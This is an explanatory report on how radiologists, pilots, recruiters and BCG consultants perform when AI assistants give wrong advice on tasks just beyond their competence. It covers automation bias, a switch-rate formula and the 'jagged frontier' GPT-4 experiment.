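# How professionals perform on tasks just outside an AI assistant's competence

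## What it means for a task to lie outside an AI assistant's competence

Radiologists, management consultants, programmers and other professionals now do part of their work with an AI assistant, meaning any AI system that gives them advice or draft work, from a program that reads X-rays to a chat model such as GPT-4. These assistants do some tasks better than others, and how hard people find a task does not predict how well an assistant will do it. A professional can therefore hand over a task that the assistant tends to get wrong. Experiments on this situation usually compare people who have the assistant with people who do the same task alone.

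In some of these experiments, the assistant made skilled people perform worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* found that consultants who used GPT-4 on a business case outside its abilities were right less often than consultants without it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions harmed radiologists' diagnoses when the radiologists were already confident. These results are puzzling because participants in both experiments were free to ignore the AI, so they ought to have done at least as well with it as without it.

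In decision theory, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information cannot make a rational person foreseeably worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the argument with a horse race in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Horses A and B are equally likely to win, and a bet on either gains $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it does not, so the best choice is not to bet. But A has a three-in-four chance in rain and B has the same chance in sunshine, so a bettor who waits for a free weather forecast and backs the horse it favors can expect to gain 25 cents (¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2). The argument also covers unreliable advisers. A bettor who gets a tip from a stranger at the track learns only that the stranger said it, and a rational bettor gives that fact whatever weight it deserves.

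The conditions of Good's proof can fail when people work with an assistant. The proof assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but often they do not. They may show automation bias, which Agarwal and colleagues define as giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, or automation neglect, which is giving it too little. The proof also assumes that the advice adds to what the person would have known anyway. A consultant who has the assistant summarise some interviews, and then skips the interviews, has replaced one source with another. Finally, Good's guarantee applies only to the expected result across everything a person might learn, so the person can still do worse on a single case, or on one kind of case that an experimenter has picked out.

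### Where the boundary runs

A task lies outside an AI assistant's competence when the assistant, used in the ordinary way, tends to give a wrong answer. The consulting paper introduced the idea of a jagged frontier, an uneven boundary of AI ability where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. In places the paper defines the frontier by how people perform with the AI, so that assistance improves performance inside it and worsens performance outside it. This makes harm outside the frontier true by definition. If the frontier is defined by the assistant's own answers instead, experiments can test whether people who use the assistant outside it do worse.

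Whether a task lies outside an AI assistant's competence depends partly on the prompt and the version of the model. The consulting researchers ran several rounds of pretests to place their tasks inside or outside the AI's competence, and all their participants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with default settings. They designed the hard case so that pasting in the instructions would not solve it, and expected GPT-4 to struggle unless a person guided it extensively. A better prompt might have produced the right answer from the same model. A later model might solve the case from the instructions alone, and the researchers warn that a new release can bring any given task within AI's competence. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, adds that small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the context can turn a right answer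 into a wrong one in ways that users struggle to predict.

The claim that a task is "beyond AI" is incomplete without the model, the date and the prompting method. The relevant measure is how often the assistant is right on that kind of task under those conditions.

### Helpful and harmful switches

A helpful switch is a case in which a person who would have been wrong ends up right because of the assistant. A harmful switch is a case in which a person who would have been right ends up wrong because of it. Four numbers determine how the two balance. Let h be the person's accuracy without help and a the assistant's accuracy on this kind of task. Let r be the chance of a helpful switch when the assistant is right and the person would be wrong, and w the chance of a harmful switch when the assistant is wrong and the person would be right. Then:

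change in accuracy = a(1 − h)r − (1 − a)hw

The person can gain from the assistant when it is right and they would have been wrong alone. These cases make up a share a(1 − h) of the total, and the person accepts the assistant's answer in a fraction r of them. The person can lose when the assistant is wrong and they would have been right alone. These cases make up a share (1 − a)h, and the person gives up their correct answer in a fraction w of them.

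For example, a person might be right 80% of the time alone, accept a needed correction 60% of the time, and let wrong advice talk them out of a right answer 25% of the time. If the assistant is right with probability a, its advice raises the person's accuracy by 0.12a and lowers it by 0.2(1 − a). These are equal at a = 0.625, so the advice does harm overall whenever the assistant is right less than 62.5% of the time. The person's accuracy drops from 80% to 76% with an assistant that is right half the time, and to 60% with one that is always wrong. This happens even though they resist wrong advice three times in four and accept good advice much more readily than bad.

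The break-even point is hw / (hw + (1 − h)r), and it rises with the person's own skill. A skilled person has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. Keeping r at 0.6 and w at 0.25 gives these figures:

| Accuracy alone | Help does harm if the assistant's accuracy is below | Change with an assistant right 20% of the time | Change with an assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
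| 50% | 29.4% | −4.0 points | +25.8 points |
| 80% | 62.5% | −13.6 points | +8.8 points |
| 95% | 88.8% | −18.4 points | +0.3 points |

Harm therefore need not begin where the assistant's competence ends. The expert in the bottom row does slightly worse even with an assistant that is right 85% of the time, while the person in the top row does better with one that is right only 40% of the time. The table assumes that experts give way to wrong advice as often as everyone else. If the expert's w were 0.1, the break-even point would fall to 76%. Only experiments can show whether experts are that resistant to wrong advice.

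The formula also treats the person's errors and the assistant's as unrelated. That is doubtful when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, since a blurred image may cause both to err. Measuring h separately on the tasks the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong would fix this. The formula also omits two rarer paths, in which people end up right although both they and the AI began wrong, or abandon a right answer that the AI shared. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) includes both in its list of all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer.

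To observe switches directly, researchers need each person to answer once before seeing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios based on these first answers. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of useful corrections that people accept, which corresponds to r. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, or 1 − w. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start don't affect either ratio. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer.

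The method has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no independent human answer before the AI comes in, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. When the assistant is present from the start, a comparison between groups shows only the net change. A four-point fall in accuracy could result from ten points of harmful switches and six of helpful ones, or from four points of harmful switches and no helpful ones.

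### Three questions and what each requires

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that performance fell, that people relied on the assistant too much, and that they did not notice it was failing.

To show that performance fell, a study needs a control group that does the same task without the assistant. Counting the people who submitted the assistant's wrong answer is not enough, because some of them would have been wrong anyway. Studies that use seeded errors, which is wrong advice that experimenters insert on purpose to see whether people catch it, need a control group for the same reason. Because a is zero on seeded items, they are a good way to estimate w, but they do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary work or how much the assistant helps the rest of the time.

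Overreliance means following the assistant when one's own judgement would have been better. Much of the literature judges this by the outcome of each case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, uses "over-reliance" for what this report calls a harmful switch. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading by outcome. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers in the rare case where the AI errs, grading by outcome counts a sensible choice as overreliance. They would instead grade the strategy, treating deference as appropriate when the person should expect the AI to do better, given the information at hand.

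Whether people seem to rely on an AI too much or too little can depend on the standard used to judge them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe experiments in which people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Researchers who judged reliance by outcomes attributed most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong recommendations, and so to overreliance. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often people side with the AI when the two disagree, and comparing that rate with the rate a rational decision-maker would choose. A higher rate counts as overreliance. A separate loss comes from siding with the AI on the wrong occasions, which can happen even at the ideal rate.

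*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can follow advice more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Its participants received advice that was right on 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, they followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Because most of the advice was right, following it more often still raised the share of appropriate choices from about 62% to 67%.

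To show that people relied too much on an assistant, researchers need to compare its accuracy when it works alone on the task with people's accuracy without it. They also need to establish what people could have known about the assistant. Without the assistant's own score, a fall in performance could reflect misplaced trust in its answers, distraction, or time lost on prompting.

Whether people noticed that the assistant was wrong is harder to measure, because their final answers don't reveal it. Someone who submits the assistant's wrong answer may be sure of it, or may suspect it is wrong but have nothing better. Researchers therefore have to ask how confident people are before they learn the result, and then check their calibration, which is how well that confidence matches how often they, or the assistant, are right. *Knowing About Knowing* uses a simple measure, the number of answers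 people think they got right minus the number they did get right. If people are as confident on tasks the assistant fails as on tasks it handles, they have probably not noticed the failures. The control group's confidence matters too, because people can be overconfident without any AI.

Raees and Papangelis found that only 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed included ratings of people's confidence in their decisions. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so most of this literature provides little direct evidence about professionals.

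### Reasonable trust that fails on one class of tasks

Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time on nine-tenths of a professional's tasks and 18% of the time on the remaining tenth. The professional is right 80% of the time on both kinds and cannot tell which kind a task is. Always following the assistant would raise the professional's overall accuracy from 80% to 90%, but lower it from 80% to 18% on the remaining tenth. An experiment that sampled only from that tenth would record the large drop, even though its participants were following a rule that makes them more accurate in the rest of their work.

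The figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show the same reversal on a smaller scale. If its participants kept their habits of following or rejecting advice on a class of tasks where the advice was right only 25% of the time, the group that followed advice more often would choose appropriately about 46% of the time, and the more sceptical group about 50%.

For Gans, the difficulty is one of information, because users see an assistant's average quality but need to know its reliability on the task in front of them. The average can also overstate the quality they experience, since in his model tasks land more often in the wide gaps in the assistant's knowledge, where it is weakest. He compares that knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans between its pylons, where the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the way on the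 long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing.

If the professional in the example could recognise the bad tenth of tasks and do them alone, overall accuracy would rise to about 96%. Fok and Weld illustrate this skill with a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. They can do so because snow is easy to see, whereas tasks on either side of a jagged frontier may look alike.

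## Screening aids and recruiters before chat assistants, up to 2022

Research on this problem began in aviation. By the 1990s computers had taken over much of the monitoring in airliner cockpits, and the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators suspected that the computers were replacing some human errors with new ones. They called this pattern automation bias and divided it into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

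### Cockpit simulations

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

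Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students followed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, the aid raised the overall score. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked. The abstract of the 1999 paper describes the unaided students as the better performers, but they did better only on the events the aid missed.

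The students thought the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine, though they later said on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. That test had no unaided control group, but in a separate study 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

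Skitka also tested remedies in an experiment with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did ordering students to verify every instruction or showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching them about omission and commission errors cut the number of false instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. A likely reason is that a false instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen draws attention to a missing one.

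### Mammograms that the software failed to mark

The same question arose in medicine with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scans a mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer. Readers are supposed to examine the image themselves first, then look at the marks, then decide whether to recall the patient for more tests. The older systems used rules based on features their designers specified, such as a lesion's shape, size and texture, according to Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. In the United States, the share of digital screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

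A British trial of one such system, R2 ImageChecker, found no significant effect on readers' average performance. But the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They included 30 cancers, chosen so that the software had marked only ten correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the patients with cancer that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

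| How the software had handled the cancer | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

If the two groups were equally able, readers lost more than half of their correct recalls on unmarked cancers when they had the software, so w in the switch formula would be at least 0.54. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on any mammogram. With those six excluded, recall of unmarked cancers was 54% without the software and 33% with it, which gives a w of about 0.39. Both values of w are well above the 0.25 assumed in the earlier example.

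However, the researchers did not assign readers at random, so the groups may not have been equally able. The group with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are consistent with that group being more reluctant to recall anyone, which could explain part of the gap. Patient Care's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports a smaller effect from another comparison, in which doctors identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it. For marked cancers, the figures were almost equal, at 82.7% and 83.1%.

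Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could mislead readers. They may have stopped searching too early, or they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance, and so used the software to diagnose as well as to detect. Taking reassurance from an unmarked film can be sensible. ImageChecker placed about two marks on an average case, most of them false, so a mark was less informative than the absence of marks. In the British trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two unmarked cancers, along with six to eleven unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned from the trial what an unmarked film meant, and nobody told them that the software would do worse on the new set.

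Only ten of the 20 readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and four of those had not noticed any change in the proportion of cancers the software missed. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Alberdi et al. (2009) later objected to calling such errors "over-reliance", arguing that the word leads people to respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

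### Which readers gained and which lost

An average effect of zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such gains and losses in the British trial, where 50 readers had judged the same 180 cases with and without CAD. Using the readings made without CAD, they measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases wrongly recalled.

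With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones, so it tended to miss the same cancers that people did. The drop among the most able readers fits the fact that skilled people have more right answers that they could switch to wrong ones.

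But the evidence for the loss is weak. It comes from about 90 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing the pattern. They also used the same unaided results both to identify the ablest readers and as the baseline. Some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse the next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because readers' ability scores had no statistically significant correlation with the share of cancers they recalled. But the p-value was 0.08, which doesn't rule out a correlation. The researchers also found no significant effect on the ablest readers when they analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately.

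### Routine use

Studies of everyday screening found a different kind of harm. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. After those centres introduced CAD, false alarms increased and biopsies rose by 20%, according to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, adds that the readers' overall accuracy fell. It also describes a 2011 study in which CAD led to more recalls without helping readers find more of the cancers.

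In the laboratory, by contrast, readers with CAD had recalled slightly fewer healthy patients. The rarity of cancer in ordinary screening may explain the difference. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software places two marks per case, readers must dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks to find those five women. In an experiment where half the cases are cancers, they dismiss far fewer false marks for each cancer. Fenton's comparison was also observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed.

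These results apply to the older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of a newer AI system.

### Wrong diagnoses of skin cancer

CAD only marked places to look, but by 2020 researchers were testing neural networks that suggested a diagnosis. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians such advice in several forms, one of which listed a probability for each possible disease. Good advice helped the non-experts. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* (Springer Nature Communities), the team describes also testing what they called "rogue" AI. Its faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

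Experts therefore face the risk with little of the benefit. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of reviews, reports that the share of cancers caught rose with AI help from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists, but only from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists. All of these studies used selected images, so the gains could differ in a clinic.

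### Recruiters and the incentive to stop checking

The harm described so far came from an assistant's mistakes, but a better assistant could also lead to worse decisions, because people stop checking it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) set out an economic model of this and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to interview and receives a payoff of 1 for a right decision. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes the candidate is good with probability p. The recruiter can go with the more likely answer or make an effort that always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by C. Effort gives the higher expected payoff only when p lies between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI moves p closer to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

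Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the AI leaves the recruiter 75% sure, checking is worth 0.80 and accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 85% sure, accepting is worth more than checking, and accuracy drops from 100% to 85%. Accuracy climbs back to 100% as the AI approaches perfection, which makes the curve U-shaped. The recruiter still benefits from the better AI, because the payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.85, which is consistent with Good's theorem. An employer who wants accuracy and doesn't bear the effort of checking is worse off when accuracy drops.

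Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, averaging about $40, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications solely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with their AI, unless they were in the control group, and got feedback on each. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

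He randomly assigned recruiters to no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that gave the true answer. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the AI | Time per application |
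|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The best-supported result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. The weaker AI slowed recruiters down compared with having no AI, while the better one did not speed them up. Neither AI significantly changed how many sections of an application they opened.

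The results on accuracy are much less clear. The one-point gap between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI led to worse decisions depends on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that measure, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Experienced recruiters got most of the benefit.

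The study is now known for a stronger result than its data support. In the data, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* states that they made worse ones, in a passage quoted by the economist Jason Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Collins also points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so they would have gained about eleven percentage points by accepting every recommendation. The model does not account for this because it assumes that effort always reveals the truth, whereas recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. On these figures, recruiters lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

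Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Any of these words could have changed how hard people worked.

The recruiters had an error rate to guide them, Skitka's students had a warning and a set of reliable gauges, and the mammogram readers had experience with the software and could see the film themselves. Each of these assistants did one narrow job and produced a mark, an instruction or a score. These experiments did not show how professionals would handle an assistant that takes on almost any written task, explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, and comes with no error rate for the task at hand.

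## The 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was an assistant of this broader kind. That May and June, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested the model with its staff. A team of academics advised on the design and analysed the data BCG collected. The team's first author, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, had run the recruiter experiment. Three of his co-authors worked at BCG, and another, Karim Lakhani, advised the firm on AI strategy.

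The team released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a working paper in September 2023. At the time, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professionals' performance, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The journal *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026. The revision kept the main result but changed some other numbers and the description of the task that GPT-4 failed.

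### How BCG ran the experiment

BCG's chief executive invited all the firm's individual contributors, staff who do not manage others, by email. Of the 852 who signed up, 758 took part, about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the participants as junior, with up to four years of work experience on average. Just over half had been at BCG for a year or less.

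The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a set of tasks about inventing a shoe and 373 others to a business case about a clothing company. Within each set, they randomly split people into three groups. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4 on a company platform that worked much like ChatGPT, and the third had the same platform plus an overview of how to write prompts, with videos and documents. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's unaided skill.

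Consultants who made an honest effort earned an "office contribution" credit that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost it, and BCG told the supervisors of the top 20% how well they had done. BCG did not reward speed, because it does not judge its consultants on hours spent as long as they deliver on time. But people working on the business case could submit as soon as they finished, so anyone tired of a five-hour session had a personal reason to hurry.

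### The shoe tasks and the "jagged frontier"

The 18 shoe tasks covered a product launch, from listing ten ideas for an underserved sport or market to writing slogans and a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had given useful answers to simple prompts for this kind of work. Compared with the unaided group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and had their answers graded 30% to 34% higher.

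The 2023 working paper reported that gain in quality as 38% to 42.5%, and its abstract said "more than 40%". Two people graded each answer for that version, and three did for the published one. With the new grades, the unaided group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.38 out of 10, and the gain from GPT-4 fell from 1.56–1.75 points to 1.31–1.48. Graders with experience in shoe design later regraded all 18 tasks and gave GPT-4 users scores 36% to 39% higher than the unaided group's. When design graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%. GPT-4 clearly helped on these tasks, but the size of the benefit depends on who grades and what they grade.

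The researchers coined "jagged frontier" for the boundary between work that GPT-4 did well and work that it got wrong. Mollick, a co-author of the paper, explained the phrase to a wider audience in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023). He compared AI's abilities to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others, with distance from the centre of the castle representing a task's difficulty. In his example, GPT-4 was good at writing a sonnet but kept missing the word count for a poem of exactly 50 words, though the two tasks might seem equally hard. This was because GPT-4 processes text in tokens, chunks that do not line up neatly with words. The phrase caught on in the industry, and by 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was talking about "artificial jagged intelligence".

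### The Kleding case

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company. In the baseline task, consultants advised its chief executive on which sales channel could drive profit growth: its own stores, franchised stores or the internet. In the main task, they had up to an hour to write him a memo of 500 to 750 words recommending which of three brands (Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids) he should invest in to increase revenue. They had to support their choice with data or quotations and suggest creative ways to improve the brand.

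The consultants worked from a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete enough to pick a brand from it alone. But details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and a careful reader of both would pick a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. The graders' rubric includes a sample answer from the stores case that combines the two sources. It cites the head of finance on why bigger stores cost more to run and recommends closing the large stores opened since 2015, none of which had made a profit.

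The case was hard to find because the AI "proved surprisingly capable", as the researchers wrote in the working paper. They started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews and adapted it over several rounds of pretests.

The researchers' accounts differ on whether GPT-4 could solve the final case. Mollick wrote that BCG selected it so that the AI could not reach the right answer. The working paper says the team designed it so that GPT-4 "would make an error". Candelon and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, and say that people could solve the case by prompting it to think the problem through. The published version also says that GPT-4 needed human guidance to succeed. This weaker description is the safest, and it means some consultants may have got the right answer from GPT-4.

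Choosing a case that consultants would find manageable also made a large drop in correct answers more likely. If only half of them had been able to solve it unaided, using GPT-4 could not have lowered the share of correct answers as much.

### How much worse the consultants did

Consultants with GPT-4 picked the right brand less often than those without it, finished sooner and wrote memos that graders found more coherent.

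| Group | Picked the right brand | Average time | Coherence of memo (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (129 people) | 84.4% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 (119 people) | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with prompting overview (125 people) | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

GPT-4 alone lowered accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, and GPT-4 with the overview lowered it by 24.5. The standard errors give 95% ranges of roughly 4 to 24 points and 14 to 35 points, so accuracy clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Adjusting for people's baseline results, backgrounds and prior use of AI hardly changed either estimate.

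Consultants who solved the baseline case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, and those in their first year at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely. But Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered performance by 17% even among the people who had ranked highest on the baseline task.

Summaries of the experiment often confuse percentages with percentage points. Across both GPT-4 groups, 65% of consultants were right, compared with 84% of the unaided group. That is a fall of 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms, which is the figure that Fortune (2023) and BCG gave. The main text of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* correctly gives 19 percentage points, but the abstract of the published version describes people using AI as "19% less likely" to be right. A 19% fall from 84% would mean that 68% of them were right, rather than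 65%.

Consultants took 18% less time with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with GPT-4 and the overview. The 18% drops to about 12% after adjusting for how fast each person did the baseline task, so some of it reflects who was in the group. Mollick concluded that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel", the phrase Dell'Acqua had used for recruiters who stop checking a good AI. The shorter times fit that explanation but do not prove it, because GPT-4 also speeds up the writing. On the shoe tasks, people with GPT-4 alone worked 28% faster and did better work. The consultants did not run out of time, since even the unaided group used less than two-thirds of the hour on average.

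### How many consultants GPT-4 led astray

If GPT-4 always pointed to the wrong brand, a in the switch formula is zero, and the change in accuracy is −hw. The harmful switch rate w is then the drop in accuracy divided by the unaided group's accuracy. This is 0.139 / 0.844, or about 16%, for GPT-4 alone and 0.245 / 0.844, or about 29%, for GPT-4 with the overview. Out of 100 consultants who would have picked the right brand on their own, about 84 still picked it with GPT-4 alone, and about 71 with GPT-4 and the overview.

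These rates are lower than in some of the older experiments. Skitka's students followed 65% of their aid's false instructions, and the mammogram figures implied that readers lost between 39% and 54% of their correct recalls on unmarked cancers. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but the consultants do not look unusually gullible. Much of the large drop in accuracy came from using a case that so many consultants would have answered correctly without the AI.

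The true harmful switch rates could well be higher, because GPT-4 may sometimes have been right. If it pointed to the right brand 20% of the time, and consultants who needed this correction accepted it 60% of the time, w would have to be about 23% with GPT-4 alone and 39% with the overview to produce the same results. The simpler estimates are also net figures, so any helpful switches would offset an equal number of harmful ones.

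The estimates also include everyone who had access to GPT-4, whether or not they asked it to choose a brand. Almost 98% of consultants with access used it at least once, but some may have picked a brand themselves and used GPT-4 only to polish the memo. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that researchers later sorted the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 by how they worked with it. If only half of them let it recommend a brand, and all the harm fell on that half, the rates of correct answers in that half would be about 33% and 58%. The results therefore show that most consultants with access reached the right answer, but not that most people who saw a wrong recommendation rejected it.

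### Better-written memos with the wrong answer

BCG consultants who had not taken part, along with business students, graded the memos for how clear, persuasive and well supported they were. The researchers did not tell them which brand was right. GPT-4 raised the scores by 18% and GPT-4 with the overview by 25%, and it improved wrong memos as well as right ones. Adding the estimated effects of GPT-4 to the unaided averages gives these approximate scores:

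| Group | Memos with the right brand | Memos with the wrong brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 with prompting overview | 7.4 | 6.8 |

A wrong memo written with GPT-4 therefore scored about a point higher than a right memo written without it. This is a problem for managers who don't redo the analysis, because the quality of the argument is one of the few signs they have of whether the author did the work. It was already a weak sign without AI, when right memos scored only about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. If only some people on a team used GPT-4, a manager who ranked the team's memos could easily put wrong ones above right ones. The share of wrong memos also rose from 16% without AI to 35% with it.

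The scores for wrong memos are imprecise because the unaided group wrote only about 20 of them. The people who wrote wrong memos also differed between the groups. Most consultants working without AI got the answer right, so those who were wrong with GPT-4 included people who would have been right on their own and may have been better writers. The researchers removed some of this difference by adjusting for the score of each person's baseline memo. The graders were also judging presentation, and a manager who knows the client or asks the author a few questions might catch an error that a grader with a rubric would pass.

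### Why training may have made things worse

Consultants in the overview group had about 30 minutes of training. The trainers explained good prompting, showed them an example and let them practise with GPT-4 on the baseline case they had just finished. According to Candelon and colleagues, the training for the Kleding case included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems. This group still had the lowest accuracy of the three groups.

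The evidence that the training did harm is weak. The trained group did 10.6 points worse than the other GPT-4 group, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 points worse to 1 point better, so the training may have made no difference. The evidence is stronger that a warning and half an hour of practice did not protect people, since the trained group still did far worse than consultants without AI.

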